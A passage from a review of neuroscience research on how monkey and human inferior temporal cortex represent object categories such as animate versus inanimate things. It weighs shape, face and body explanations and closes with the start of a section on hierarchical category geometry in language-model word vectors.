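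Kiani and colleagues suggest that these categories are missing because they have little relevance for a monkey. This explanation fits cars badly, since they do form a group in the tree, and the researchers doubt that the monkeys had a category of cars. Pictures of cars probably resemble one another more than pictures of furniture or food do, which could be enough to group them. A node in the tree is therefore weak evidence that the animal has the corresponding concept.

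Neurons can carry information about a category even when the tree has no node for it. Dehaqani, Vahabie and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal dynamics of visual category representation in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, reanalyzed the same 674 neurons with a separability index, which divides the scatter between category averages by the scatter within categories. This index can detect a difference between two categories even when their members overlap too much to form clusters. It separated cars from furniture, cars from tools, and natural from artificial objects. The researchers also scored tree nodes using only activity from 155 to 175 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Natural objects scored 0.73 and artificial ones 0.55, and both counted as above chance, though by a looser standard than the 2007 study had used. IT responses thus distinguish some inanimate kinds, but these kinds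 form much weaker groups than faces or hands.

### Tests with simpler image features

Kiani and colleagues tested whether animals group together in IT only because their pictures have similar colours or edges. They built trees from differences in pixel values, from a standard mathematical description of the images, and from simulated V1 cells. None of these trees contained the categories.

They then tried more complex features, using an early computer model of the ventral stream. They created 674 units and tuned each to a picture chosen at random from the set. The units were about as selective as real IT neurons and tolerated changes in an object's position and size, but the categories still didn't appear in their responses. Kiani and colleagues concluded that experience, and possibly evolution, tunes IT neurons to features useful for telling categories apart.

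The experiment rules out only these particular features. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found that other simple image models also failed, but they acknowledge that no finite set of tests can exclude every explanation based on visual features. By contrast, Baldassi, Alemi Neissi and colleagues (2013) concluded that shape similarity explained the responses of the IT neurons they recorded better than category membership did.

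### What single neurons contribute

Kiani and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on half of the pictures to assign each one to one of ten categories. It classified 86% of the remaining pictures correctly. When they assigned the pictures at random to ten groups of the same sizes, accuracy fell to 50%. Chance was this high because one group, "other inanimate objects", held about half of all the pictures. However, the test was somewhat favourable because the ten categories had already matched nodes in a tree built from all the pictures, including those held out for testing.

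Single neurons were less reliable. The researchers classed 255 of the 674 neurons (38%) as category-selective, meaning they responded significantly more to one category, or one combination of categories, than to anything outside it. Of these, 54 preferred human faces, 36 human bodies, 26 hands and eight cars. Only six were selective for animate things as a whole, and none for inanimate things as a whole. The division between animate and inanimate things, the widest in the tree, therefore depends almost entirely on the pattern across many neurons.

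Even a selective neuron responded more strongly to some pictures outside its preferred category than to some inside it. This overlap largely disappeared when the researchers averaged the responses of 10 to 20 neurons with the same preference, because the exceptions differed from neuron to neuron. Neurons also helped distinguish categories they did not prefer. For example, activity across the population still distinguished four-limbed animals from fish after the researchers excluded from the analysis every neuron that responded most to either.

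In 67 of the 186 cases where a neuron was selective for a combination of categories, the combination matched a higher node of the tree, such as all faces or all primate faces. Such nodes make up only 1.3% of the possible combinations, so the neurons' preferences were not random. Some of the tree's upper structure is therefore visible in single neurons, although its top division hardly is.

### The widest division appears late

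Dehaqani and colleagues followed IT responses in windows of 20 milliseconds and found that categories at the middle levels of the tree became separable before those at the top level. The separability index for faces against bodies began to rise 82 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the index for primate against other faces at 83 milliseconds. The index for animate against inanimate things rose only at 106 milliseconds, about the same time as the one for individual human faces. A linear classifier produced earlier times overall but also separated faces from bodies before animate from inanimate things.

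Clustering gave the same result. Faces formed a group in the window from 85 to 105 milliseconds, and bodies formed one about 10 milliseconds later. The animate pictures formed a single group only in the late window.

Dehaqani and colleagues attribute the order to visual similarity. Faces share many features with one another and few with bodies, so the boundary between faces and bodies is sharp. Members of a wide category such as animals have less in common. Faces alone don't explain the order, because when the researchers left out the face pictures, responses still separated bodies from inanimate objects earlier than they had separated the full set of animate things from inanimate ones. The animate group may form partly from narrower groups that appeared first, but timing alone can't show that one causes the other.

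### The same pictures in four people

Kriegeskorte and colleagues looked for the same category tree in humans. They showed 92 of the pictures to four people in an fMRI scanner, each for 300 milliseconds, while the participants reported colour changes in a small cross at the centre of the screen. As in the monkey experiment, nobody had to categorise anything. For each person, the researchers analysed the 316 IT voxels that had responded most strongly to the pictures in separate runs. The study reuses Kiani's monkey recordings, so only its human data are new.

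The human tree has two levels. The first separates animate things from inanimate ones, and the second separates faces from bodies within the animate group. Fruit and vegetables are on the inanimate side with man-made objects. The monkey tree for the same 92 pictures is very similar.

The experiment with 92 pictures could not show whether human IT has the finer branches found in monkey IT with more than a thousand pictures. The set had few examples of any narrow category, the response to a single picture is noisy, and fMRI can miss fine distinctions.

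To measure how strongly the division between animate and inanimate things shapes the distances, Kriegeskorte and colleagues defined the category-boundary effect. They ranked all the distances in an RDM, converted them to percentiles and calculated

mean percentile of pairs that cross the boundary − mean percentile of pairs on the same side of it.

The effect of the animate–inanimate boundary would be zero if the boundary made no difference, and about 50 points if every pair that crossed it were further apart than every pair on the same side. In human IT the effect was 36 points. In early visual cortex, the region around V1, it was 7 points with 224 voxels, 5 with 1,057 and 2 with 5,000, and the 2-point effect was not significant. Most of the animacy distinction therefore arises after the first stages of the ventral stream.

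However, the RDMs of IT and early visual cortex correlated at 0.38, and pairs that were further apart in early visual cortex tended to be further apart in IT, both within categories and across the boundary. The pictures all appeared at the same size and in the same place, so the early responses probably reflected the objects' shapes. IT seems to keep some of this similarity in shape and add a strong category boundary.

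The category structure, including this boundary, hardly changed when Kriegeskorte and colleagues excluded the two best-known category-selective areas of human visual cortex, the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area. They suggest that these areas are conspicuous concentrations of features that also exist more widely in IT. Excluding them does not remove every neuron that responds to faces, so face selectivity could still be a cause of the animate group.

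### How much the two species share

Across all pairs of the 92 pictures, the human and monkey RDMs correlated at 0.49. The correlations within smaller sets show how far this agreement goes beyond the animate–inanimate boundary:

| Pairs compared | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| All 92 pictures | 0.49 |
| Animate only | 0.51 |
| Inanimate only | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
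| Faces only | 0.31 |
| Human faces only | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Animal faces only | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Natural objects only | 0.19 |
| Artificial objects only | 0.23 |

The animate pictures included both faces and bodies, which separate in both species, and that division alone could have raised the correlation for animate things, which was 0.51. Within faces the correlation dropped to 0.31, and within human faces or animal faces alone it was not significant. The agreement among faces may therefore come partly from the difference between human and animal faces. Similarly, the correlation was significant for bodies overall but not for non-human bodies alone. It was 0.53 for human bodies, but those pictures mixed whole bodies with body parts.

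The sets without significant agreement contained only 12 pictures each, or 66 pairs, so a modest correlation could easily have gone undetected. Or the two species may represent faces differently. Human faces were further apart in human IT than in monkey IT. Monkey and ape faces were further apart in monkey IT, but this difference was not significant.

The inanimate pictures provide the clearest evidence that monkey and human IT agree on more than the categories. The correlation between the two species is low for these pictures, but the pictures don't form major subgroups in either tree, and the correlation remains when natural and artificial objects are analyzed separately. Kriegeskorte and colleagues conclude that IT combines a categorical representation with a continuous one, and that the continuous part may reflect a form of visual similarity.

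### Monkeys in the scanner

The human–monkey comparison involved different measurements as well as different species, because the monkey data were spikes and the human data were blood-oxygen signals. In *Intrinsic structure of visual exemplar and category representations in macaque brain*, Liu, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2013) removed the difference in measurement by scanning awake monkeys with fMRI while they viewed isolated objects. Responses in IT again separated animate from inanimate things, and faces formed a group within the animate category. The pattern was clearest in area TE, the anterior part of IT. V4, the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex had either no category structure or a different one.

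The face patches inside IT also had a different structure, with responses that separated faces from everything else and grouped body parts with inanimate objects. Animacy is therefore not the widest division in every part of IT, and a tree for the whole region depends on which parts an experimenter samples.

Bell, Hadj-Bouziane and colleagues (2009), in *Object representations in the temporal cortex of monkeys and humans*, had already scanned both species while they viewed blocks of faces, body parts, objects or places. Because the experimenters chose these four categories in advance, the study couldn't reveal a tree as clustering individual pictures can, but it did map the categories on the cortex. In both species, some regions responded more strongly to animate things and others to inanimate things. Face regions bordered body-part regions, and object regions bordered place regions. The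 grouping in the distances between response patterns thus has a rough counterpart in the layout of the cortex.

### What people add when they judge similarity

Distances between neural responses matter more if they are related to what an animal perceives. Kiani and colleagues trained a third monkey to release a lever when a second picture was identical to the first, and tested it with 44 pictures from the original set. The pictures' categories did not affect the reward. The monkey was better at telling two pictures apart when they had produced more different responses in the other two monkeys' IT, with a correlation of 0.44. The researchers call this test preliminary. Pictures that look alike would also be easy to confuse, so the result doesn't show that the monkey was using categories.

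Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, collected similarity judgments for all 96 pictures from the human fMRI experiment, the 92 above and four more. Sixteen people who had not been in the fMRI experiment dragged the pictures around a circle on a screen and placed similar objects close together. The instructions did not specify what kind of similarity to use. After arranging all 96 pictures, each person arranged smaller sets that a program selected to refine the least certain distance estimates. An hour of arranging was enough to estimate all 4,560 distances for one person.

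The judgments had the same widest division as IT, between animate and inanimate things, and they also separated faces from bodies. But they contained two more divisions that were weak in IT, one between humans and other animals and one between natural and man-made objects. In the tree of judgments, the division between humans and other animals was wider than the one between faces and bodies, so a human face was grouped with a human body before it was grouped with an animal's face.

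The distances in human IT correlated with the judgments at 0.39 overall, 0.34 among animate things and 0.19 among inanimate ones. No other brain region or image model that Mur and colleagues tested matched the judgments as well. But human IT was more similar to monkey IT than to the human judgments, despite differences in species and measuring technique.

Mur and colleagues also compared how categorical the two sets of distances were. They fitted a model with four divisions (animate–inanimate, face–body, human–non-human and natural–artificial) to each person's RDM, after equalising how much people differed from one another. The model explained 31% of the variance in the judgments and 21% in IT. Noisier brain data therefore don't fully explain why the groups are clearer in the judgments.

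Kiani's explanation for the missing inanimate categories was that furniture and tools may matter little to a monkey. People use these objects every day, yet human IT also showed only a weak division between natural and artificial objects, even though people readily made this division when they arranged the pictures. Daily relevance alone is apparently not enough to produce a strong group in IT, although this test covered one broad division and not furniture or tools separately.

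Mur and colleagues suggest that IT contains features for distinctions important to all primates, while other brain systems add distinctions more specific to humans. The task could also explain part of the difference. The people in the scanner were watching a small cross and had no reason to think about the objects. Those who arranged the pictures could think about them for an hour, and fifteen of the sixteen said they had grouped objects by meaning. The only participant who reported arranging them by shape produced distances closer to those of simple image models than to everyone else's.

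Either way, a language model that matches human judgments does not necessarily match IT. Separating people from animals and tools from plants would improve a model's match to the judgments, but those divisions are weak in IT.

### Category names and visible features

The IT tree could reflect membership in categories, or visible parts and properties that members of a category share. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur, 2016) compared these explanations using the same 96 pictures and the existing fMRI data and judgments. The researchers asked 15 people to describe each picture by the categories it belonged to, such as "mammal" or "hammer", and by its visible features, such as "tail", "circular" or "green". Another 14 people checked which descriptions applied to which pictures. After removing faulty descriptions and merging near-duplicates, the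 researchers had 114 category and 120 feature descriptions.

Each description has the value 1 for a picture it applies to and 0 for one it doesn't, with values in between for some merged descriptions. If *f*(*k*, *i*) is the value of description *k* for picture *i*, the predicted distance between two pictures is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*(*k*) [*f*(*k*, *i*) − *f*(*k*, *j*)]²,

where the weights *w*(*k*) can't be negative. Suppose "has a tail" has a weight of 0.4. It then adds 0.4 to the distance between a cat and a cup but nothing to the distance between a cat and a monkey with a tail. Jozwik and colleagues fitted the weights on 88 pictures and predicted the distances among the other eight, repeating this until they had a prediction for every pair. With only one weight per description, this method is far less flexible than an encoding model.

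In IT, the category and feature models predicted the distances about equally well. Combining them did not significantly improve the predictions, so they seem to explain largely the same variation. Neither reached the noise ceiling, so some reliable structure in IT remains unexplained. In early visual cortex, none of the models significantly predicted the distances.

For people's judgments, unlike for IT, the category model clearly outperformed the feature model. It came close to the noise ceiling, and adding features to it didn't help. The feature model predicted the division between animate and inanimate things but not the four groups of humans, other animals, natural objects and man-made objects. People's judgments therefore contain category information that this list of visible features can't provide, while IT showed no sign of such additional information.

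Jozwik and colleagues interpret the IT result to mean that IT's features are useful for recognising categories and are "stepping stones" towards a representation of meaning. They also note that deep neural networks trained to recognise object categories predict IT better than earlier image models did. This fits the idea that useful category features can be learned from images, but it doesn't show whether the tree in IT reflects categories or the features themselves.

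The 96 pictures can't settle this either, because so many of the features are correlated with the categories. "Head", "skin", "hair" and "nose/mouth" were among the feature descriptions most closely related to the IT distances. These visible parts belong almost exclusively to people and animals. Separating a response to animals from a response to heads and faces would require pictures that have one without the other, such as animals with no visible face or objects that look like animals.

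## Whether shape, faces and bodies explain the animate–inanimate division

Shared shapes, faces and bodies could explain why pictures of animals group together in IT. To test this, researchers have used pictures in which shape varies independently of category, or in which every kind of animal appears both as a face and as a body. The animate–inanimate division is still present in these experiments, but it is weaker than the tree from 2007 suggests.

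### A monkey recording that divides objects by area

Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership*, analysed the responses of 94 neurons in anterior IT of two monkeys. The monkeys saw 213 grey pictures at five per second while they watched for a red triangle. Most objects appeared in two versions, such as two hats or two accordions. Like Kiani and colleagues, the researchers measured distances as 1 − *r* and built a tree with average linkage.

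The top division of this tree separated objects largely by area rather than by animacy. Every object fitted into a circle of the same diameter, so area here means how much of that circle the object fills. A face fills most of it, while a guitar or an ant fills very little. Objects of above-median area made up more than 60% of one branch and only about 20% of the other, whereas animate things made up about 40% of both. Area also correlated at −0.69 with the objects' positions along the first principal component, the direction in which the responses varied most. However, the first two components together accounted for only about 15% of the variance.

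Other clustering methods gave a similar result. Baldassi and colleagues also used *k*-means, which sorts items into a fixed number of groups. With two groups, the share of animals in each differed by about 7 percentage points, no more than expected by chance. With 15 groups, on average about four matched a semantic category such as fish, five matched a set of similar shapes, and three matched a low-level property such as area. More than half of the groups that matched a semantic category matched a visual one even better. For example, faces fell into a larger group of round things that included a cup and a ball.

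Four-limbed animals were the main exception. In a further analysis, one branch held 73% of them and almost nothing else, and none of the visual measures explained the grouping. But the larger cluster containing this branch also included cars and four-legged grand pianos. The researchers suspect that their measures missed some visual property these objects shared with the animals.

### Reading out animacy without a cluster

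Baldassi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell the members of each category from all the other objects. With the full set of pictures, the classifiers succeeded for every semantic category, even musical instruments, which are presumably not a meaningful category to a monkey. They succeeded because the set included pairs of pictures that looked nearly the same, so a classifier trained on one accordion could recognise the other.

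To remove this advantage, the researchers chose subsets in which no two members of a category had similar shapes or low-level properties. Classification accuracy then fell to chance for most semantic categories, including faces. It stayed above chance for birds, four-limbed animals, insects and animate things as a whole. These results are tentative, because only the classifier for round objects remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

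A classifier, like an encoding model, can give little weight to the properties that dominate the distances, so it could find the animals even though the tree split the objects by area. This does not require the neurons to carry a clean animacy signal. Baldassi and colleagues think the classifier found a boundary with a few compact groups of animals on one side, even though those groups were far apart. Such a boundary is easy to find in a space with 94 dimensions.

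### Why the two monkey recordings disagree

Both teams recorded from anterior IT and measured distances in the same way, but their experiments differed in several other respects:

| | Kiani and colleagues | Baldassi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 674 | 94 |
| Selection of neurons | Every neuron they could isolate | Only neurons that responded to at least one picture |
| Pictures | 1,084, in colour | 213, in grey |
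| Part of anterior IT | Wider area, probably including face patches | About 5 by 4 mm, with little or no overlap with face patches |
| Units in the model of shape | 674 | 24,451 |

The number of neurons is probably not the main reason. According to Baldassi and colleagues, earlier work found that adding IT neurons to a sample gradually increases the amount of information it contains but doesn't change the kind. Their sample also contained no unresponsive cells.

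Colour is a more serious possibility. Human skin and much animal fur have pinkish or brownish hues, which could have caused the animate pictures to group together in the 2007 study. Several experiments in humans found an animacy distinction with grey pictures, so colour isn't necessary for the distinction in people, though it may be in monkeys.

Kiani's set also contained many similar pictures of the same kind of thing, which the significance test did not account for. This could inflate the scores of narrow categories such as human faces, but it hardly explains why nearly all the animate pictures, from insects to hands, ended up in one branch.

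The sampled area matters most for faces. Baldassi and colleagues found no neuron sharply tuned to faces, whereas 54 of Kiani's neurons preferred human faces. Baldassi and colleagues accept that a wider sample would very likely have produced a pure cluster of faces. The animate branch in the 2007 tree may therefore be due in large part to neurons that respond to faces and bodies. Baldassi and colleagues say the cause remains uncertain without a reanalysis of Kiani's data or, better, new recordings with grey versions of the same pictures.

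Kiani's case against an explanation by visual features rested partly on a model with only as many units as recorded neurons. Baldassi and colleagues used a larger model of shape, with 24,451 units, which was a more powerful measure of shape similarity. It accounted for many of the groups they found in IT, which also weakens Kiani's case.

### A map with two axes

Area and animacy could both organise IT if they are separate axes of one map. Bao, She and colleagues (2020) proposed such a map in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, based on macaque experiments that combined fMRI, electrode recordings and electrical stimulation. One axis runs from animate to inanimate and the other from stubby to spiky. The stubby–spiky axis resembles Baldassi's area gradient because a stubby object fills more of a circle drawn around it than a spiky one.

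Bao and colleagues took the axes from AlexNet, an artificial network trained to recognise objects in photographs, using the two main directions of variation in one of its later layers. The researchers named one of these directions "animate", but the network processes only images, so an object's position on this axis depends on its appearance and can be found without knowing whether it is alive.

The two axes divide objects into four quadrants, and Bao and colleagues found a network of cortical regions for each. The face patches make up the stubby-animate network, and the body patches make up the spiky-animate one. The other two networks respond to stubby and spiky inanimate objects. The map repeats three times along IT, and responses depend less on viewpoint with each repeat. If this account is right, two general axes explain the face and body patches without a separate principle for faces.

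*High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* (2023) found the same four networks in two more monkeys. The two animate networks overlapped with stripes of cortex that respond more strongly to animate things, but the four networks could not account for the gaps between those stripes, so two axes are too few to describe the whole region.

The same kind of space also describes cells in tree shrews, small mammals with a simpler visual system. In *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025), cells preferred different parts of the space, and some were selective for faces. Even in V2, an early visual area, the preferences of example cells fell in three of the four quadrants. A preference for one region of this space may therefore reflect fairly simple features, so it is weak evidence that a cell represents animals.

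### The two axes in people

*Mapping object space dimensions* (Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers, 2025) reviews two attempts to find the map in humans with fMRI. One found responses to all four quadrants, but the regions largely coincided with known face and body areas, and the map didn't clearly repeat. As in the monkey study, the faces in the pictures were all stubby and most of the bodies were spiky, so a region that responded to faces would have looked like one that responded to stubby animals.

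Yargholi and Op de Beeck (2023) separated the two properties with 52 pictures. They used 13 each of faces, bodies, man-made objects and natural objects, and every category contained both stubby and spiky items. They measured spikiness as

aspect ratio = *P*² / (4π*A*),

where *P* is the length of the object's outline and *A* is its area. A circle scores 1, a square 1.27, and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide 3.85. Object-selective regions strongly distinguished the categories, and animate from inanimate things, but had only limited tuning for aspect ratio. V1 represented aspect ratio more strongly.

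Kidder and colleagues suspected that fMRI might be too slow to detect a brief response to aspect ratio. They recorded EEG from 20 people who viewed the same 52 pictures, as well as silhouettes of them, at five pictures per second. Linear classifiers then tried to read out each property at every moment:

| Property | Time of peak | Accuracy, full pictures | Accuracy, silhouettes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
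| Stubby or spiky | 93 ms | 57% | 63% | 50% |
| Animate or inanimate | 118 ms | 61.5% | 56% | 50% |
| Which of the four categories | 125 ms | 35.5% | 31% | 25% |

Information about aspect ratio peaked first and, in the full pictures, did not last as long as the other two kinds. Removing the details inside the outline strengthened it and weakened the other two. However, the animacy distinction did not depend on aspect ratio. A classifier trained to separate animate from inanimate things using only pictures of stubby things also worked on pictures of spiky ones, and vice versa.

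These timings don't show that aspect ratio organises high-level visual cortex. EEG locates signals only roughly, and the early peak could come largely from V1, where the fMRI study had found more information about aspect ratio. The experiment also can't separate animacy from face and body selectivity, since every animate picture was a face or a body.

### Animals and tools with the same shapes

Comparing animals and objects that have similar outlines tests the role of shape more directly. Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen did this with fMRI in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*. After they controlled for similarity in shape, animacy still explained part of the difference between response patterns.

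He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, used 512 grey images of 16 animals and 16 tools. Half the animals and half the tools were round, and the rest were elongated. To check that the animals and tools were matched in shape, the researchers calculated "gist statistics" for each image, 512 numbers that measure how strongly edges of eight orientations and four scales appear in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid. By this measure, a squirrel was on average no more similar to another round animal, such as a turtle, than to a round tool, such as a steering wheel.

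Twenty people viewed these images in the scanner. The researchers had used other pictures to locate four regions in each person that responded more to animals than to tools. All four regions still responded more to the animals when the gist statistics matched. Classifiers could decode both shape and category from these regions, but they decoded category more accurately.

He and colleagues compared the distances in these regions with two model RDMs. In one, animals resemble each other and tools resemble each other. In the other, only the animals resemble each other, so a hammer is as far from a comb as from a squirrel. The animals-only model fitted better, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.42, close to the noise ceiling, and a second experiment with 20 new people confirmed this. Kiani's tree had a similar imbalance, with clear groups among animals and almost none among objects.

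Gist statistics describe only the coarse layout of an image. Each average covers one-sixteenth of the picture, so an eye or a paw has little effect on it. The animals in this experiment therefore still differed from the tools in having heads and limbs, and the experiment rules out overall shape as the explanation for the animal response, but not faces and body parts.

### Electrodes in human visual cortex

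Evidence closer to single neurons comes from three people with epilepsy. Surgeons had placed small grids of 96 electrodes in the patients' lateral occipital cortex to look for the source of their seizures, and Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024) recorded from four of these grids for *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*. Most of the data are multi-unit activity, the combined spikes of several neurons near an electrode, so they are coarser than the monkey recordings.

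The patients viewed 54 grey pictures, one for each combination of six categories and nine shapes. Of the 237 electrode sites that responded to pictures, 39 (16%) were selective for shape alone and only eight (3%) for category alone. At 114 sites (48%), the effect of one property depended on the other. One site, for example, responded strongly to a bunch of grapes but not to other fruit or to most other objects of the same shape. This response could reflect the texture of the grapes or some other detail.

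In the four grids, the distances between response patterns correlated at 0.10 to 0.20 with people's judgments of similarity in shape, but at no more than 0.03 with their judgments of similarity in category. One grid was a partial exception, as it responded more to animals than to any other category, and its response patterns to a rabbit, an owl and a fish were distinct from those to the other pictures. Bougou and colleagues think this grid was probably in a region that responds most strongly to bodies.

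Yet linear classifiers could read out category from all four grids. They could do so even when trained on some shapes and tested on others, although accuracy fell in two grids. As in Baldassi's data, the classifiers detected categories that weren't apparent from the distances. Bougou and colleagues suggest that the classifiers combined signals from many sites, each selective for a particular mixture of shape and category.

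These recordings differ from the fMRI results of He and colleagues, in which category was stronger than shape, but the difference may come from where each study measured. He and colleagues chose regions that responded more strongly to animals or tools, whereas the patients' needs determined where the electrodes went. Each grid covered only 4 by 4 millimetres, and the one that responded more strongly to animals may have been the only one inside an animal-selective region. Both results make sense if animals form a group in a few patches, while shape dominates much of the cortex between them.

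### A scale from insects to people

The experiments so far treat animacy as a yes-or-no property. Several fMRI studies instead found a scale in human visual cortex, on which mammals are furthest from objects and insects closest. Some researchers took this to mean that the cortex represents how much an animal can think, feel and act. But a cat is also easier to recognise as an animal than a stingray is, so the scale could reflect appearance alone.

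Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) tried to separate these explanations in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*. They asked 16 people how much each of 40 animals could think and feel, and averaged the answers to rate each animal's agency. They also measured visual categorisability, which is how easily an animal can be recognised as an animal from its appearance. One measure was the animal's distance from the animate–inanimate boundary of a classifier trained on an image-recognition network's responses. Another was based on how quickly people spotted each animal among other items. They then chose 12 animals for which agency was almost unrelated to the classifier measure. For example, a dolphin and a trout may be about equally easy to recognise as animals, but people credit the dolphin with much more thought.

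Seventeen people viewed these animals in the scanner, along with humans and three kinds of inanimate things. The researchers trained a classifier on brain responses to other pictures to tell animate from inanimate things. An item's animacy score was how far its brain response fell on the animate side of the classifier's boundary. Humans scored highest. Reptiles and insects scored so low that, on average, the classifier labelled them inanimate.

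The correlation between agency and these scores was 0.30 (Kendall's τ), and fell to 0.23 when the researchers removed the contribution of visual categorisability. The correlation for visual categorisability was 0.23, and fell to 0.12 when they removed the contribution of agency. Combining the measures gave a correlation of 0.37, close to the noise ceiling of 0.39. Visual categorisability mattered more towards the back of the region, and agency more towards the front.

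This is good evidence that ease of recognition is not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that visual cortex represents minds. With only 12 animals, many other properties could put the animals in the same order as agency does, and neither measure directly captures how much an animal's face or body resembles a person's.

### Faces and bodies as the source of the scale

Ritchie and colleagues (2021) tested this last possibility with fMRI, using a face picture and a body picture of each of 24 animals, from mammals to invertebrates, and six pictures of inanimate natural things. According to Leys and colleagues, similarity to human faces and bodies explained most of the variance in the response patterns, and an animal's position on the scale typically explained nothing further. A monkey's face resembles a human face more than an ant's does, so regions tuned to human faces and bodies would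 produce the scale without representing kinds of animals.

Ritchie and colleagues attribute much of the apparent animacy scale to selectivity for faces and bodies, whereas Bao and colleagues explain the face and body patches by a general animacy axis.

Leys, Ritchie and colleagues then recorded EEG from 25 people who viewed the same 54 images. They trained classifiers to distinguish faces from bodies, mammals and birds from other animals, and all 48 animal pictures from the six inanimate ones. For all three distinctions, accuracy began to rise about 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared. For the first two, it peaked at around 150 milliseconds and then declined. Accuracy for animate against inanimate had no clear peak. It was lower than for the other two between 124 and 180 milliseconds, but it was the only one still above chance after 400 milliseconds.

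An analysis of the distances between pictures gave a similar result. A simple animate–inanimate model fit better between 300 and 500 milliseconds than between 100 and 300, while the animal scale fit better in the earlier period. However, the fit of the animate–inanimate model was not significant at any single time point.

Leys and colleagues conclude that the animal scale largely reflects selectivity for faces and bodies. The shared timing fits this explanation but does not strongly support it. When they compared the EEG with Ritchie's fMRI data, the match with occipitotemporal cortex also peaked at about 150 milliseconds, so almost any distinction that depends mainly on this region might peak then, whatever its origin.

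The evidence for a separate, later animacy signal is more seriously limited, because the only inanimate pictures were six images of flowers, mushrooms, fruit and vegetables, with no man-made objects. The classifiers were tested on new viewings of the same pictures, so they could have succeeded by recognising those six images.

The timing also differs from Kidder's experiment, where animacy peaked at 118 milliseconds. The choice of animals may explain part of the difference. Leys and colleagues point out that earlier sets contained many mammals, whose faces and bodies resemble human ones, so selectivity for faces and bodies could have produced an early animacy signal. Their set gave equal weight to fish, reptiles and invertebrates. In monkey IT, too, the division between faces and bodies appeared before the one between animate and inanimate things.

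### Animacy among fifteen properties

Small sets of pictures can separate only a few explanations at a time. In *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026) used fMRI data from three people who had each viewed 8,640 photographs of 720 kinds of objects. The researchers compared animacy with 14 other properties, including size, naturalness, agency, the ability to move and "humanness", a rating of how similar a thing is to a human.

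The familiar map appeared in all three people, with alternating zones that preferred animate and inanimate things. But each of the other properties also produced a smooth map, and many still did after the researchers removed everything those properties shared with animacy. A smooth animacy map is therefore weak evidence that animacy organises the cortex.

To compare the properties, Stoinski and colleagues calculated how much each one improved the prediction of brain responses. The answer depends on which other properties are already in the model, so they averaged over every possible combination. For a property *p*, the score is

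mean over all sets *S* of [*R*²(*S* and *p*) − *R*²(*S*)],

where *S* is any selection of the other 14 properties and *R*² is the share of variance that the model explains. There are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, such selections.

Animacy contributed in several regions, but no property was dominant everywhere. In the fusiform face area and the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies, the ability to move contributed considerably more than animacy did. Humanness also contributed greatly in the face area. Both areas responded more to large animals than to small ones, which an earlier study had not found. Since small animals include many insects, this difference could be another sign of the scale from insects to mammals.

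Stoinski and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis did not separate these properties from selectivity for faces and bodies. Things that rate highly for movement or humanness usually have a face and a body. And because the ratings applied to kinds of objects, not individual photographs, they can't show whether a response depended on a visible face.

### What remains categorical

After these controls, the best-supported claim is that a linear readout can separate animals from other things across large changes in shape. EEG data showed this across stubby and spiky pictures, and Bougou's electrode recordings showed it for categories more generally. The evidence from monkey studies without look-alike pictures is weaker.

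Evidence that animals form a compact group is more local. Some regions of human visual cortex respond similarly to animals of different shapes, but neither Baldassi's neurons nor most of Bougou's electrodes did. Human faces alone don't explain the special status of animals in human visual cortex. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Animate Categories Show Higher Cross-Duration Representational Selectivity in Ventral Occipitotemporal Cortex*, compared responses to pictures shown for 33 and for 500 milliseconds. Brief pictures of animate things evoked patterns more specific to their own category than brief pictures of inanimate things did, even without the pictures of human heads. Visual similarity within each category explained only part of the effect. The set still included animal faces and human bodies, though, so a broader selectivity for faces and bodies could be responsible.

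The scale from insects to mammals is the weakest evidence for a taxonomy in visual cortex, because similarity to people can produce the same order. The order could also have different causes in language models and visual cortex. A text-only model might place mammals further from objects than it places insects because people write about the two groups differently, while visual cortex might do so because mammals look more like us.

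## Nested categories in the geometry of language-model word vectors

Any category tree in a text-only language model's vectors must come from text. Researchers have found such a tree in several models but explain it differently. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the requirement that a concept's vector should change one thing in the model's output and leave the rest alone. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive much of the same structure from how often words appear near one another.

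### Concepts as vectors

Park and colleagues studied unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each candidate for the next token. Earlier work had represented a contrast such as male against female by the difference between the vectors of paired words, such as "king" and "queen". "Animal" has no such pairs, because no word is the non-animal counterpart of "dog". Park and colleagues instead defined a concept's vector by its effect when added to the model's final activation. Adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely but not change the odds of "dog" against "robin", or of an English word against its French translation.

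This requirement determines how the animal vector relates to every word. Let *v*(animal) be the concept vector and *g*(*w*) the unembedding vector of word *w*, after a transformation described below. Adding *v*(animal) to the activation raises the score of *w* by *v*(animal) · *g*(*w*). The odds between two animal words stay the same only if both scores rise by the same amount. With a suitable choice of origin, this gives

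*v*(animal) · *g*(*w*) = *b* for every animal word, and 0 for every other word.

"Cat" and "dog" are then animal words to exactly the same degree. In a trained model, Park and colleagues expect the values only to cluster near *b* and near 0.

The same reasoning leads to their main prediction about nested categories:

*v*(animal) · [*v*(bird) − *v*(animal)] = 0.

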